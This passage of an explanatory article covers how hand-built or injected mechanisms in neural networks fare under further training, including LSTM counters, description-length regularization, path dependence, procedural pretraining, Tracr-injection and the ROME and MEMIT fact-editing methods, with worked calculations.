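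The starting weights may be part of the reason. The cross-entropy loss removes the small factor a(1 − a), where a is a unit's activation, only at the output. Gradients are still multiplied by this factor at hidden units, so a hidden unit whose activation is close to 0 when it should be close to 1, or the reverse, receives very little correction.

### A counter that is exactly right

KBANN began with imperfect rules, so changing them could improve the network. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) instead built a network that needs no improvement. It handles strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as *aaabbb*. The network reads one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each symbol that could come next. It can't predict how many a's there will be, but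 once the first b appears, the rest of the string is determined.

The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that it updates at every step:

new memory = f × old memory + i × g

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new information g to add. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. Lan and colleagues set the biases of both gates to 127, which makes f and i practically equal to 1. They set the other weights so that g is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. As the network reads *aabb*, one memory cell then holds 1, 2, 1 and 0. Once the b's begin, the network predicts another b while this count is above zero and the end of the string when it reaches zero. After each a, the network gives a probability of 0.7 to another a and 0.3 to a b, which are the true probabilities of the process that generated the strings.

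This network made no errors on strings from n = 1 to n = 1,500, and Lan and colleagues state that it is provably correct for any n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in the usual way, with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

Its count seemed to leak, and a short calculation shows how a tiny leak can stay hidden on short strings. Suppose f is 0.9999 instead of 1, while the network still adds exactly 1 for each a and subtracts exactly 1 for each b. The a's come first, so they fade for longer than the b's, and the final count is

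−(1 − fⁿ)² / (1 − f)

instead of zero. For n = 21 this is −0.04, which the output layer can easily treat as zero. For n = 73 it is −0.53, more than half a symbol off. This is an illustration with one convenient value of f, but it resembles what Lan and colleagues saw in the trained network, where a memory cell that appeared to do the counting fell slightly below zero towards the end of the string.

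A counter therefore tolerates much smaller weight changes than a KBANN rule. The unit for "A if B and C" works with a range of weights, because its input only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. A counter's error grows with the length of the string, so even a small change to a gate will produce a wrong answer on a long enough string.

Lan and colleagues measured the loss at weight settings close to the hand-built network's, to see whether training would keep the hand-built weights. They did not train the network any further.

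### Training from a correct starting point

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran the direct test. They started from networks that already gave the right probabilities and let training continue. Their six tasks were:

- aⁿbⁿ
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters
- matched brackets of one kind
- matched brackets of two kinds, which requires the network to remember which kind it opened last
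- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a toy fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

Abudy and colleagues built the starting networks for nested sums and toy English by hand, but several others came from earlier automatic searches.

They compared three penalties on the network's weights, and also trained some networks with no penalty. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2, which is closely related to weight decay, adds up their squares. The third penalty, discussed below, is the length of the network's description in bits.

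Two of the three experiments used a genetic algorithm for training, which makes randomly altered copies of networks in a large population and keeps those with better scores. The algorithm could change both the weights and the layout of the network in the first experiment, but only the weights and biases in the second. The third experiment used ordinary gradient descent on the three tasks for which a correct network could be made from smooth functions. Gradient descent can't minimise the description length, so this experiment used only an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty.

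Abudy and colleagues measured the average number of bits a network needs to encode a test string and compared it with the lowest possible average. A gap of 1% means that the network needs 1% more bits than this minimum. The results for gradient descent were as follows.

| Test gap (%) | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
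| One kind of bracket | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Every run ended further from the optimum than it began. Without a penalty, the gap grew by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and each figure comes from a single random seed. The gap grew more with an L1 or L2 penalty. In five of those six runs, the network also fitted its training data worse than before, so overfitting can't have been the main cause. The penalty had made the weights smaller but the predictions worse. Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength in this experiment, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

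The genetic search produced a wider range of results. When it could change only the weights, the gaps on aⁿbⁿ were between 0.1% and 0.2%, with any of the penalties or none. On toy English, the gap reached 12.7% with L1, 39.3% with L2 and 38.4% with no penalty. The amount of drift therefore depends heavily on the task, and it would be too strong to say that training destroys perfect solutions.

### Why a perfect solution need not be a minimum

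The loss that training minimises comes from a finite sample, and the frequencies in a sample differ a little from the true ones. The aⁿbⁿ experiment is simple enough to check how much this matters. After each a, the true probability of moving on to the b's is 0.3. The published loss of the correct network on the 500 training strings is 1,531.77 bits. That is the cost of 500 moves to b and 1,289 additional a's:

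500 × log₂(1/0.3) + 1,289 × log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 1,531.8

In this sample, the a's ended 500 times out of 1,789, or 27.9% of the time. A network that predicts 27.9% instead of 30% needs 1,529.1 bits for the training strings, so its training loss is lower than the perfect network's, but it needs about 0.17% more bits than the perfect network on new strings. With gradient descent and no penalty, Abudy and colleagues' network ended at 1,529.5 bits with a test gap of 0.2%. Adjusting this one probability to the sample would account for almost all of the drift, without any change to the counter.

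But a small test gap doesn't prove that the counter is intact. Strings missing from the training sample add nothing to the training loss, so a network can get them wrong without raising that loss. The test set in this experiment includes long strings, but it weights each one by its true probability. With a 0.7 chance of another a each time, fewer than one string in 100 billion has n of 73 or more. A network that miscounts from there on would have almost the same test score as a perfect one. In the first genetic experiment, one of the networks trained with L1 gave zero probability to a valid symbol in some aⁿbⁿ strings, yet its test gap was only 0.2%. Testing every length equally, as Lan and colleagues did, would reveal such a failure much better.

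Gradient descent on a linear network would at least not change behaviour that the training data never exercise. It can change such behaviour in a counter, because the same gates process short and long strings. An adjustment that slightly improves the predictions on short strings can therefore break the count on long ones.

Unlimited data would remove the sampling error, but the perfect network would still not be a minimum under L1 or L2 regularization. The gradient of its prediction loss would be zero, but an L2 penalty of strength λ would add a gradient of 2λw for each weight w. The total gradient would therefore be nonzero unless every weight were zero, so training would move the network away from the perfect weights.

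For the hand-built LSTM, this effect is very large because its gates need large weights to stay fully open. The squares of the 16 large weights and biases in its memory cell add up to about 400,000. With λ = 0.1, the weakest setting that Lan and colleagues tried, the L2 penalty is about 40,000, while the prediction loss is 0.358. Even with λ = 0.00001, the penalty would be about 4, or 11 times the prediction loss. Lan and colleagues found that under either L1 or L2, the nearby minimum was a network with a lower total loss but worse accuracy than the hand-built one.

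They also found that even without the penalty, the perfect network did not have the lowest training loss. One of their trained networks reached a prediction loss of 0.357, slightly lower than the perfect network's 0.358, although it correctly predicted only about 65% of the predictable symbols in the test strings.

These are measurements on particular networks, but El-Naggar and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Lan and colleagues, mathematically analysed a simpler kind: recurrent networks with a single layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. They worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for such a network to count, and showed that the weights that make it count correctly are not optimal under two common losses, cross-entropy and mean squared error.

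A network with one such unit shows why the two are unlikely to coincide. To count, the unit must carry over its old value with a weight of exactly 1, and an a must add exactly as much as a b subtracts. The minimum of the loss depends on which strings are in the sample, so it could meet these conditions only by chance or if something in the objective favoured them.

### Rewarding a short description

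The description-length objective favours such exact values by adding two quantities, both in bits:

total = length of the network's description + length of the data's description, given the network

The length of the data's description is the usual prediction loss, since a string needs fewer bits when the network assigns it a higher probability. The length of the network's description replaces the L1 or L2 penalty. Minimising the sum of the two lengths is called the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Memorising a chance pattern in the sample shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the network.

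Lan and colleagues write every weight as a fraction and encode the sign, the numerator and the denominator, as do Abudy and colleagues. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which takes 13 bits including the sign, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes 57. L2 instead penalises 0.1 about 20 times as heavily as 0.02234, because 0.1 is the larger number. A weight of exactly 1, which a counter might need, takes only 7 bits, and the 127 in the hand-built LSTM takes only 19. Lan and colleagues chose 127 over 128 because it has one fewer binary digit.

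Under this objective, the hand-built LSTM scored 3,920 and the best trained one 5,880. The two predicted the training data almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference came from the long fractions in the trained weights. Lan and colleagues also found that the hand-built network had the lowest score in its neighbourhood. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they explored the neighbourhood by shifting the weights in random directions, which turns almost any short fraction into a long one. An incorrect network with equally simple weights would probably also have had the lowest score in its neighbourhood.

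Abudy and colleagues' genetic searches are a better test, because their random changes can move a weight from one simple value to another. With the description-length penalty, the search kept the networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and single brackets at essentially the same size, with test gaps of at most 0.1%. But the starting networks for these three tasks came from earlier searches with the same kind of objective, so their stability is not very surprising.

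The two hand-designed networks are more informative. When the search could change the layout as well as the weights, it cut the description of the network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431 with no loss in test performance. It cut the description of the toy-English network from 870 bits to 414, with a test gap of 2%. In both cases the behaviour largely survived, but much of the hand-made design did not. That result would not suit someone who wanted to keep a particular mechanism, for instance because they understood it.

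When there is little training data, the objective can also give a slightly wrong network a better score than a correct one with a longer description. For two kinds of bracket, the perfect network took 579 bits to describe and about 2,122 to encode the training data, about 2,701 in total. The search found a network that took 327 bits to describe and 2,130 to encode the data, 2,457 in total. Its test gap was 2%, or about 0.05 extra bits per string. Because its description is 252 bits shorter, it would keep the better score until the training set had grown from 500 strings to roughly 5,000.

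The main practical obstacle is that the description length is not differentiable. When a weight changes from 0.1 to 0.1001, its length jumps from 13 bits to 51, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow. Abudy and colleagues had to use the genetic algorithm, which ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per search, while their gradient-descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. Every genetic search started from networks with descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, whereas a language model has billions of weights. They suggest looking for a smooth approximation that would keep the preference for simple weights, and they expect the benefits to carry over to transformers, but they tested neither idea.

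## How long does a network's starting point shape what it becomes?

Every network starts from some set of weights, though few start from experts' rules or hand-built counters. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, use the term "path dependence" for the degree to which the result of training depends on the starting point and the order of training, and not only on the data and the objective. They care partly because a safety check halfway through training is of little use if later training replaces what was checked.

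### What path dependence predicts for an edit

If path dependence is high, mechanisms that form early in training persist and later ones build on them, so small differences at the start can lead to different final networks. If it is low, training reaches much the same result by any route and often replaces clumsy early mechanisms with better ones.

An early edit should therefore strongly influence the finished network if path dependence is high, because most of the network has yet to form around it. The network would end up much the same without the edit if path dependence is low.

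A late edit changes a network that has already settled on a solution. With high path dependence, we might expect further training to undo a small edit by returning the network to that solution, but a large enough edit to push it into a different solution, where it stays. With low path dependence, a late edit survives only if too little training remains to remove it.

Low and high path dependence should be easiest to tell apart after long training. The effect of an edit should shrink towards zero if path dependence is low, and level off above zero if it is high. A linear network can show either pattern, depending on whether its training includes weight decay.

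Path dependence may be several properties, although these predictions treat it as one. Runs from different starting points could end up alike because they all form the same mechanisms early and keep them. Evidence that runs end up alike is therefore not enough to show that training would erase an edit.

### Do weights stay near where they started?

Some older evidence suggests that hand-made changes survive training. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) marked the starting weights of small image networks with the letter *a*. They did this by setting every weight outside the letter's shape to zero in the grid of weights between the two hidden layers. They then trained the networks to recognise 369 kinds of handwritten symbol. In a network with 512 units per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000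 epochs, and most of the weights had changed very little.

In a network with 256 units per layer, the letter faded and then disappeared when training became unstable and the loss shot up. The threshold for stable training was about 300 units. Jesus and colleagues never saw a network reach a good solution far from its starting weights.

The hand-made letter survived long training, but only in the sense that the weights stayed similar. Marked and unmarked networks reached about the same loss, so removing the mark would have done little to lower it. The loss also contained no weight decay, which would have shrunk the weights inside the letter.

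Earlier results from Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, seem to contradict this. He trained a network with 819,557 weights to recognise handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training data by epoch 100, but its weights kept moving long distances through a flat region, where moving did not change the error, until he stopped training at epoch 200. He also trained a network for 10 epochs, made five clones and trained each on the same data in a different order. The clones ended up roughly as far from each other as networks that had started from different random weights.

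Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured distance. Jesus and colleagues averaged over the weights, while Lipton measured the total distance. If each of his 819,557 weights moved by just 0.01, the total would be about 9, which sounds large even though each weight has barely changed. Lipton also used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, and both can keep weights moving after the network stops making errors. Neither study varied these settings to test which of them mattered.

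### When does the outcome become fixed?

Two networks can be far apart and still have much the same solution. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, therefore looked at what lies between them. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with the data in different random orders and with different random distortions of the images. They then mixed the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, in 30 proportions:

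αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

They counted the two copies as lying in the same low-loss region if the error of these mixtures never rose more than 2 percentage points above the copies' average error.

When Frankle and colleagues copied a network before any training, the worst mixtures of the copies' weights did no better than random guessing, except in the smallest network. But the outcome settled early in training. Copies of VGG-16 ended in the same region if they separated after 1.5% of training, and copies of ResNet-20 did so after 3%. Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, which learned from a much larger collection of photographs, took 16% and 20%. Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, so the researchers repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length training run after the split, and got the same results.

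This makes Lipton's clones less puzzling, because they could have been far apart in a single broad region. He inferred from the distances between them that they were heading for different minima, but he did not report the error at points between them. Frankle and colleagues' smallest network learned the same handwritten digits, and its copies ended in one region even when they were trained separately from the start.

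Frankle and colleagues varied the order of the data, not the weights, so they did not directly test edits. Their results still suggest that an early edit could change which region a network ends up in, and that a small edit made later probably would not. The small edit could still last, because a flat region contains many weight settings with the same error.

They also describe a hand-made change whose success depended on timing. They deleted all but the 16.8% of ResNet-20's weights that were largest after training. When they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network, it was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one. When they instead reset them to their values from shortly after training began, it matched the full network.

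### Early damage

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, asked whether a network recovers from bad early data. They trained a network to recognise objects in 32×32-pixel pictures, but at first they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8×8 and enlarging it again. However long the blurred phase lasted, they followed it with 160 epochs of sharp pictures. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, the network's final error was up to three times as high as without it.

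A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was improving fastest, and little or none later. Training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels had no lasting effect. Even pure noise did less harm than blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that blur trains the network as though pictures had no fine detail. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar sensitive periods in multi-layer linear networks, with a stronger effect in deeper ones.

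Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found this too pessimistic. He reproduced the effect with a learning rate that fell by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs on blurred pictures, training on sharp ones would start at about a twentieth of the original rate. When he reset the rate to its original value, the gap almost closed. In a second experiment, the network first trained on only 1,000 pictures, and the reset closed the gap completely.

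The falling learning rate seems to explain much of why early structure looks permanent, but it can't explain all of it, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate. Fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate, so this evidence suggests it will preserve more of the earlier structure, including edits, than further training at the high rates of early pretraining would.

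Pawlak also found that narrow damage was harder to detect and repair. When he corrupted only the pictures of certain classes, the trained network kept confusing those classes with similar ones, even though its overall accuracy could be high. An edited fact is also narrow, so overall accuracy would be a poor guide to whether the edit has survived.

### Newer evidence from language models

All of these experiments used image networks, most of them small. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion weights. For the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, they all trained mostly on English. At every size, the models that had started on something else finished with a substantially higher loss on English than those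 that had started on English.

This looks like strong path dependence, but it could also be that the models that began with English had more English training in total, because they were trained on it in both halves. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was mostly long enough for learning to level off. They also shrank the gap by replacing 30% of the training batches with English ones throughout, but this again gave the models more English. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same texts and change only their order.

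*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia language models trained on the same texts in four orders, one random and three sorted by linguistic measures of difficulty. The models went through the same sequence of training phases in all four orders, and differences in stability between the orders were smaller in larger models. This is evidence for low path dependence, though the phases are broad statistical patterns and could hide differences in particular mechanisms.

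The answer can also depend on the measure. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the effect of bypassing one layer at a time in copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The layers' ranking by importance largely persisted, while the size of each layer's effect changed.

Harwani and Zheng trained small image networks on pictures with random labels, then on the real task for much longer. Narrow networks never caught up with networks of the same size that had started on the real task, but in wide enough networks the difference almost vanished. In the letter experiment, wide networks also kept more of their starting weights. They could keep these weights and still catch up if they learn the new task largely in units that the old one hardly used. Harwani and Zheng found some support for this, since the most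 active units in the two phases generally overlapped less in wider networks. At the strictest cut-off for "most active", however, the overlap rose again in the largest networks.

If the same holds for edits, a large network may keep the edited weights and still behave almost as if nobody had edited it.

### A copied network that learned Domineering

None of these studies put a known mechanism into a network and tracked what training did to it. An informal experiment with the board game Domineering came close. In this game, one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally until one of them cannot move. The experimenter divided a 16×16 board into 16 square sectors and trained a small transformer to judge positions and choose moves. The transformer also had to predict, for each sector, the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal ones. This extra task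 made it represent these differences internally in a form that a linear formula could extract.

The experimenter then copied the small network into the first three layers of a larger one. Those layers also had new attention heads and neurons, with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new parts contributed nothing at first, so the copied part received the same signals it had learned to use. Training could still bring the new parts into use because their incoming weights were not zero.

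The larger network trained only on the game, not on predicting sector counts. The experimenter compared it with a large network that started from random weights and another that contained a copy of a small network trained without the sector task. The experimenter trained each version with three random seeds.

At the end, the experimenter fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the sector counts from the third layer's output. The probe explained about 33% of the variance in the network with the sector-trained copy and about 28% in the network that had started from random weights. It explained less than either in the network with the other copy. Copying a trained network was therefore not enough to raise the score, which makes it more likely that the sector training caused the difference.

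The difference is small, though, and a score of 33% means that training did not preserve the sector counts in the easily readable form the small network had learned. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it to play.

The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and the experimenter could not tell whether it would disappear. One way to find out is to fit a curve to the gap and extend it. A power law, which falls more and more slowly towards zero, and an exponential curve that levels off above zero both fitted the data well. The power law made better predictions when fitted to the first 20% of the training steps, but the exponential did better when fitted to the first 60%.

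Invented figures show why it is so hard to choose between them. Suppose the gap is 16 × t^(−0.25) percentage points, where t is the percentage of the run completed. A different curve, 4.5 + 4.7 × e^(−t/47), gives almost the same values:

| Point in training | Power law | Exponential that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the run | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 50% of the run | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| End of the run | 5.1 | 5.1 |
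| Ten times as long | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Between 20% and 100% of the run, the two differ by at most about 0.2 points, a gap that random variation across three seeds could easily hide. Yet one predicts that the effect will fade and the other that it will last.

The exponential is also biased, because a curve of this kind tends to level off near the point where the data stop. The experimenter knew this and offered only as a guess that the gap would settle slightly above 4 points. Only longer training can show whether it does, and the learning rate would have to stay high enough for the network to keep changing. Otherwise the gap could level off merely because training had almost stopped.

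### Structure left by procedural data

Another way to give a network a chosen starting structure is to pretrain it on procedural data, meaning data generated by simple algorithms. The experimenter chooses the algorithm, but training sets the weights, so this is not strictly a weight edit. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, copying a sequence or removing its repeated symbols. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a different task.

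In one of these later tasks, the network receives 30 pairs of symbols and has to return the partner of one symbol. Networks with random starting weights reached 11.3% accuracy, and networks that had first learned to match brackets reached 98.3%.

Pretraining might help only because it gives the weights a more suitable size. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues damaged the pretrained weights before fine-tuning, either by adding random noise or by shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent, using the most helpful kind of pretraining for each task.

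| Starting weights | Finding a partner | Addition | Sorting | Next word in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 98.9 | 87.8 | 98.7 | 41.6 |
| With noise of 0.01 | 98.6 | 77.6 | 96.0 | 41.5 |
| With noise of 0.05 | 50.8 | 62.1 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| With noise of 0.10 | 32.9 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
| Shuffled | 17.2 | 61.0 | 94.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 40.2 |

Shuffling the weights removed nearly all of the benefit for finding a partner and for addition, so the exact arrangement of the weights mattered for those tasks. For sorting, most of the benefit survived, which suggests that much of it came from the sizes of the weights.

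The effects of a bad starting point could also persist through further training. Networks that had first learned to copy sequences reached only 19.9% accuracy on sorting after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 82.7% for networks that started from random weights. When Shinnick and colleagues kept only the pretrained attention layers and reset the rest to random values, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The other pretrained weights had evidently been reducing accuracy, and 10,000 steps had not been enough to correct this.

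These results show that the starting weights affected the outcome, but they do not show that the original mechanism survived. Shinnick and colleagues applied the noise and shuffling before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they measured only performance on the new task, not whether a network that had learned to match brackets could still do so.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, comes closer to testing whether the effect of a starting point survives unrelated training. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights trained first on procedural data, then on ordinary English, code or mathematics. The procedural data could be as little as 0.1–0.3% of the total. These models needed only 55% as much English text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without procedural data. The advantage remained after fine-tuning.

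Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the early structure lasts through later training, and they cite the letter experiment as a similar finding. But the effect could last even if the structure didn't, because the structure may have helped the model learn something useful in the first part of training that then replaced it. To distinguish these explanations, they would have had to test the procedural skill after the English training. That would take some care, because they replaced the models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent each input symbol) with random ones between the two stages.

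### A compiled algorithm in GPT-2

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, specified the mechanism itself. They used Tracr to compile three short programs into small transformers, then trained GPT-2-large to imitate the internal steps of each one. The programs checked whether brackets balance, counted the letter *x* in a string, and added two numbers. The training loss had three parts:

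total loss = task loss + algorithm loss + text loss

The task loss penalised wrong answers. The algorithm loss used a linear map to translate GPT-2's internal signals into those of the compiled network, and penalised any mismatch. The text loss kept GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text close to those of the original model.

GPT-2 reached 99.9% accuracy on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, and it predicted a separate collection of text almost as well as before. It also seemed to use the injected signals, since in the bracket task, noise in the directions that encoded the program's variables did more harm than noise in random directions.

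But GPT-2 had not learned the complete algorithms. The compiled program is always right on sums in which a carry passes through every digit, such as 299 + 1, while GPT-2 scored 47.8% and a version trained without the algorithm loss scored 49.1%. On brackets, the injected version did much better on unfamiliar strings than the version trained without that loss, scoring 96.6% against 75.3% when the strings were one bracket short of balancing. It also scored 99.1% on strings with a new kind of bracket, which the compiled program cannot handle, so it must have learned something other than an exact copy of the program.

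Neither Tracr-Injection nor the 2025 procedural study tests whether a mechanism survives unrelated training. Shinnick and colleagues continued training but measured how well the network learned the new task. In Tracr-Injection, Vergara-Browne and Soto measured the mechanism itself, but they stopped training once they had injected it. They trained GPT-2 on ordinary text only while the other two parts of the loss were still maintaining the algorithm.

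Their method would allow a good test. An experimenter could keep training the injected GPT-2 on web text alone and check it at intervals. Task accuracy would show whether the behaviour had survived. The saved linear map would show whether the signals still encoded the program's variables, and adding noise to those signals would show whether GPT-2 still used them. The version trained without the algorithm loss could go through the same training, to show whether the injected algorithm lasts longer than a skill GPT-2 learned in the ordinary way.

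## How do editing methods write a fact into a language model?

Vergara-Browne and Soto had to train GPT-2 to get an algorithm into it. Changing a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, takes much less work. Some methods calculate the new weights with a formula, and others train a small second network to produce them. Most methods change the feed-forward layers, based on the hypothesis that language models store facts there.

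### A layer as a store of facts

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately. Leaving out some rescaling, a feed-forward layer works in two steps:

k = σ(Uh)

m = Wk

Here h is the signal arriving at a position, U and W are weight matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that the layer applies to each number. The vector k lists how strongly each neuron in the layer responds, and m is what the layer adds to the signal.

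*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares a feed-forward layer to a memory that returns a stored value for a key, with each neuron as a separate entry. A neuron's incoming weights respond to some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights favour the words that tend to follow that pattern. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole vector k as the key and the whole output m as the value. A single matrix W can then hold many facts, as long as Wk is close to the right value for each key.

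Meng and colleagues hypothesize that, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network turns the signal at the last token of the tower's name into a key. The layer's weight matrix W maps this key to a value that carries properties of the tower, including its location. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs "Paris". To make the model place the tower in Rome, an editor changes W so that the same key maps to a value that leads to "Rome".

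Most language models process text from left to right, so when the model reaches the tower's name, it has not yet processed the words that ask for a city. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) point out in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the key therefore depends on the subject and the text before it, but not on the question that follows. The model has to use the same value for every question about the tower, so an edit must change the location without erasing the other information in that value.

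### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues' algorithm, ROME (rank-one model editing), rewrites one fact in one layer.

They chose which layer to edit using a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. They then restored parts of the original internal signals to see which ones raised that probability again. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the name's last token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with only 1.6 for attention. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Edits there also worked best, and those at the 18th of the model's 48 layers carried over best to paraphrases.

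A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer held the original fact. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, an edit might work in a layer that never held the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and editing.

Next, ROME computes the subject's key. It runs the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts, records k at the name's last token each time, and takes the average. This makes the edit depend less on the text before the name.

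ROME then looks for a value that produces the new answer. It keeps all the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the layer's output vector at the name's last token until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. The loss also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", to preserve the model's description of what the tower is.

The last step changes the weights:

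Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the layer's second weight matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the same matrix after it.
- k is the subject's key and v is the new value, both written as columns of numbers.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of facts already in the layer. It records which directions those keys use most. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the sign ᵀ turns a column into a row.
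- Λ is a column proportional to v − Wk, the difference between the wanted value and the one the layer returns now.

Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another. This is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

The edited matrix Ŵ maps k exactly to v, because Ŵk = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk, and the factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk cancels the denominator of Λ, leaving Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which is zero if q is at right angles to C⁻¹k. Of all the matrices that map k to v, ROME's has the smallest total squared error on the old keys, provided W was already the best fit to them.

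### An example in three dimensions

Suppose each key and value has three numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1,0,0), and the new value is v = (0,1,0).

The layer currently returns (1,0,0) for this key, so v − Wk is (−1,1,0). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1,1,0). The update adds Λ to the first column of W and doesn't change the other two columns. The rows of the new matrix are (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,0,1).

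This matrix returns (0,1,0) for the key (1,0,0), as intended. The keys (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are at right angles to the edited key, and the matrix still returns them unchanged.

Most keys in a real model are neither identical nor at right angles. Suppose the Louvre's key is (0.6,0,0.8), which partly overlaps with the tower's. The layer returned (0.6,0,0.8) for the Louvre before the edit and returns (0,0.6,0.8) afterwards. This change is 60% of the change to the tower's output, so the model might also shift some way towards placing the Louvre in Rome.

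ROME uses the matrix C to limit such side effects. Suppose ordinary text uses the Louvre's direction so heavily that C has the value 10 along it and 1 at right angles to it. C⁻¹k is then (0.676, 0, −0.432), and only about 9% of the change reaches the Louvre. But the key (0,0,1), which the first version did not affect, now receives 64% of the change with the opposite sign. ROME cannot remove the side effects, but it can move them away from the directions that old keys use most.

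When C is the identity matrix, ROME gives the same result that gradient descent would eventually reach if it trained only W on this single key-value pair. Both give the matrix nearest to W that returns v for k. ROME differs from such training mainly by using C to account for the old keys.

### Many facts in several layers

The same group, in Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their algorithm, MEMIT, puts the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁ and the new values into the columns of V₁. The change to a layer's weights is

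Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R holds the current error on each new fact, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count.

ROME constrains the layer to return exactly the new value for the edited key, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the three-dimensional example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's layer would return (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the edited key, halfway between the old value and the new one. A larger C₀ would keep the result closer to the old value.

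MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first calculates what the signal at the subject's last token should be after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order: the first edit makes a sixth of the required change, the second makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest. MEMIT recalculates the signals after each edit, because changing one layer changes the keys in later layers.

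### Editing only in unused directions

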